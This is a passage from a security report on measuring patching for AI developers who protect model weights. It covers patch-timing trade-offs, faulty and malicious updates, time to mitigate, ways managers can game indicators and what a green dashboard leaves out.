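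Including the 70 open instances in the average at their current age of 29 days would not have helped, because the mean would be 5.0 days, still within the target. The 12 gateway instances are too few among the 1,000 to change the mean much, but an attacker could use them to obtain the weights.

Mixing different kinds of machine also distorts an average, as Qualys' data showed. Tenable reports that fixing half the flaws (the half-life) takes 36 days on Windows systems and 369 days on network appliances. At a constant rate of repair, 56% of the Windows flaws and 95% of the appliance flaws would still be open after 30 days.

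### How long to wait before installing a patch

A faulty patch can stop a cluster, so there is a case for letting other companies install it first. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this choice into a formula. A company should install a patch at the earliest time *t* when

*F*(*t*) × *R* + *K* ≤ *B*(*t*) × *L*

*F*(*t*) is the probability that the patch has a fault that nobody has noticed yet, and *R* is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch. *K* is the cost of installing the patch. *B*(*t*) is the probability of a break-in if the company does not patch, and *L* is the cost of that break-in. *F* falls over time as other users find the faults, while *B* rises as attack tools spread. If *K* is negligible and a break-in costs *C* times as much as a faulty patch, the rule becomes *F*(*t*) ≤ *C* × *B*(*t*).

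To estimate *F*, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Suppliers had released patches for 112 of them, and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). The median time before anyone announced a problem was 17.5 days, but the mean was 64 days because some faults took much longer to surface. Three of the revised patches were also faulty.

Beattie and colleagues suggest patching after either 10 or 30 days, because the discovery of faults slowed at about those points. But they had no usable data for *B* and left each company to estimate its own, so the 10 and 30 days mark when waiting becomes less informative, not when the two risks balance. They also acknowledge in a footnote that waiting would work much less well if everyone did it.

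The formula also generally doesn't minimize total risk, because it finds the point where the two risks are equal. Beattie and colleagues describe that point as the one with the lowest total risk, but total expected loss is lowest when one more day of waiting adds as much expected loss from break-ins as it removes from faulty patches.

Suppose a faulty patch costs $1 million and a break-in costs $100 million. In Beattie and colleagues' data, waiting 18 days would have cut the chance of installing a faulty patch from 18% to 9%, saving an expected $90,000 or so. The wait is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.09 percentage points (about 1 in 1,100) to the chance of a break-in.

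Testing further weakens the case for waiting. If staff install the patch on 5% of the machines first and the fault shows up there, it costs $50,000 instead of $1 million. Waiting 18 days then saves only about $4,500, which is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than about one in 22,000 to the chance of a break-in. For flaws that could expose the weights, $100 million may also be far too low an estimate of the loss, since a developer cannot recover weights that someone has copied. An 18-day wait is hard to justify for these flaws, although the same calculation could easily favour waiting for a minor flaw on an isolated machine.

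These figures are rough because the patches are more than 20 years old and a supplier may revise a patch to fix a problem that would not have harmed most users. A developer can replace the 18% with its own rate of failed updates.

### When the update causes the damage

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. The update changed what the software looked for when detecting attacks and did not patch a vulnerability. CrowdStrike sent such updates to everyone at once, including customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the software. A developer therefore needs to know which suppliers can change its machines without going through its staged rollout.

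The US National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified communications on 17 November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching done after October's warning about flaws in PHP had left some systems unable to restart properly. Neither account makes clear whether the patch was faulty or staff installed it badly.

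Installing a patch on a small first group of machines does not catch every fault. Microsoft attributed its 11 November outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer. A one-day test on a few machines would probably not have revealed the defect.

More patches also mean more chances of failure. If one update in 500 causes an outage, a company that installs 100 a month can expect an outage about every five months, and one that installs 1,000 can expect two a month. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some patches for flaws found by AI have caused system failures. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites former security officials who warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime.

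Some updates are malicious, like the LiteLLM packages that attackers published in 2026. A company that installed every new version within an hour would have been among the most exposed. Waiting a few days gives others time to find the malicious code, but that is not always long enough. RAND describes a 2018 case in which malicious code in a popular JavaScript package went undiscovered for nearly two months and reached 8 million downloads.

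A developer can reasonably hold routine package updates for about a week and exempt those that fix a high-risk flaw. Attackers could exploit the exemption by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix, so staff should check that the flaw is real and read the changes before installing the release. The developer can also report the share of updates that it had to reverse or that caused an outage. If that share rises while time to patch falls, staff may be cutting their testing short.

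### Measuring time to mitigate

Time to patch does not reflect how quickly a company disconnects a vulnerable gateway. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of AI*, a post on a security vendor's site, argues that companies should instead measure mean time to mitigate, the average time they take to make a threat irrelevant, with or without a patch. Attackers can now move faster than a company can test and approve an update, and for a zero-day there is no update to install.

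The post overstates how fast attackers have become. It predicts that the mean time to exploit will fall to one minute next year and concludes that half of all exploits will take less than a minute, which would follow only if the one-minute figure were a median. It also puts zero-days at 82% of exploited vulnerabilities, far above VulnCheck's 23%. The two figures may count different things, but the gap is too large to rely on the higher one.

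The basic argument still holds despite these errors, especially for AI systems. RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* points out that some weaknesses come from the way machine learning works. Developers often cannot fully patch these weaknesses and have to rely on system design, restrictions on use and monitoring. A weakness that is never fully patched has no end date from which to calculate time to patch.

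The main objection is that mitigations are harder to verify than patches. Staff can usually verify a patch by checking that the fixed version is running, but to verify a firewall rule they have to try to connect from every network where an attacker might be. For Copy Fail, they would have to try to load the affected module on every machine, and again after each rebuild. A failed test attack may only mean that the tester's attack code was bad.

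Mitigations can also lapse, and neither time to mitigate nor time to patch reflects this. Suppose staff block access to a vulnerable gateway one day after disclosure and patch it on day 20, but an engineer reopens access from day 8 to day 12. The time to mitigate is one day and the time to patch is 20 days, but attackers could have reached the flaw for five days.

General defences could also let a company claim a time to mitigate of zero for every flaw. The post recommends controls that work against any flaw, such as software that blocks suspicious behaviour, and these are already running when a new flaw appears.

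A developer can avoid this by stopping the clock only when a test shows that the attack fails on the affected machine, and restarting it if the attack succeeds in a later test. It can then publish time to mitigate beside time to patch, keeping the flaw in the backlog until staff install the patch. The indicator sheet's measure of verified mitigations uses this approach for flaws that have no patch.

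### Meeting a target without reducing the risk

Once managers' bonuses or reputations depend on an indicator, they have a reason to improve the number in the easiest way. Suppose a team has 50 overdue instances the day before its monthly report. If it lowers the severity of 30 and accepts the risk of the other 20, the report will show no overdue instances, even though none of the flaws has been fixed.

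A second measure can make each of these moves visible:

| Way to improve the number | What appears to improve | Measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the severity of difficult flaws | Backlog of high-risk flaws | Number of downgrades, and the share that an independent reviewer reverses |
| Fix easy flaws first | Mean time to remediate, number of closures | Oldest instance, and survival for each type of machine |
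| Accept risks and keep renewing the exceptions | Overdue count | Number, age and renewals of exceptions |
| Scan less often | Time from detection to fix | Scan coverage, and time from disclosure to detection |
| Close tickets before the fix works | Time to patch | Share of closed instances that fail a retest |
| Remove machines from the group | Every indicator on the sheet | Number of machines removed, with reasons |
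| Skip testing | Time to patch | Share of updates that fail |

In the example, the report would have shown 30 downgrades and 20 new exceptions beside the zero. Some of these changes could be legitimate, for instance if staff had found that a flaw was unreachable, but the board would at least know to ask about them. Downgrading a flaw does not remove it from the exploited-flaw indicator, which counts every listed flaw whatever its severity.

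Retests are useful because they do not depend on the team's records. If independent testers retest 100 of the 930 instances that staff closed in June and find four still vulnerable, about 37 of the 930 are probably still open. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 10 to 90, but even 10 would matter if they were on machines that hold model weights.

It also helps to split responsibility for the data among people with different interests. Omelchenko suggests that the vulnerability team supply ticket dates, the engineers who run the machines supply evidence of installation, and a risk or audit office interpret the result. If the vulnerability team closes a ticket before the patch is installed, it then has to explain why the engineers' records don't match. The split is less effective if all three groups report to an executive whose bonus depends on the same target.

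Each paired measure needs data and somebody to read it, and a board does not need all seven every month. It could review the five main indicators monthly and ask an auditor to make unannounced checks of the others a few times a year.

### What green does not cover

If every indicator on the sheet is green, staff are scanning nearly all the machines they know about and fixing or blocking high-risk flaws quickly. An attacker with a zero-day can still get in, because the sheet covers only disclosed flaws. RAND cites a 2017 estimate that a zero-day remained unknown to outsiders for a median of five years after an exploit developer found it. AI tools may since have shortened that time, but no patch deadline applies until someone discloses the flaw.

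A green status also does not measure exposure to stolen passwords or insiders. Anthropic acknowledges similar limits in its ASL-3 safeguards, the stronger of two tiers described in its February report. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-days.

Other controls and indicators have to cover these cases. RAND, for example, suggests limiting each researcher who works directly with the weights to taking out 1 gigabyte of data a month, with at most 50 such accounts. At that rate, copying a 1-terabyte model would take one account 1,000 months, or all 50 accounts 20 months. RAND also advises assuming that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less, which would cut the 20 months to two or less.

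Such a limit applies equally to an insider, a thief with a stolen password and an attacker with a zero-day, unless they can get around it. At level 4, RAND recommends continually testing whether the limit can be bypassed, using software inside the protected environment that tries to contact the internet. A developer could add the number of successful attempts to its indicator sheet and set the red threshold at one.
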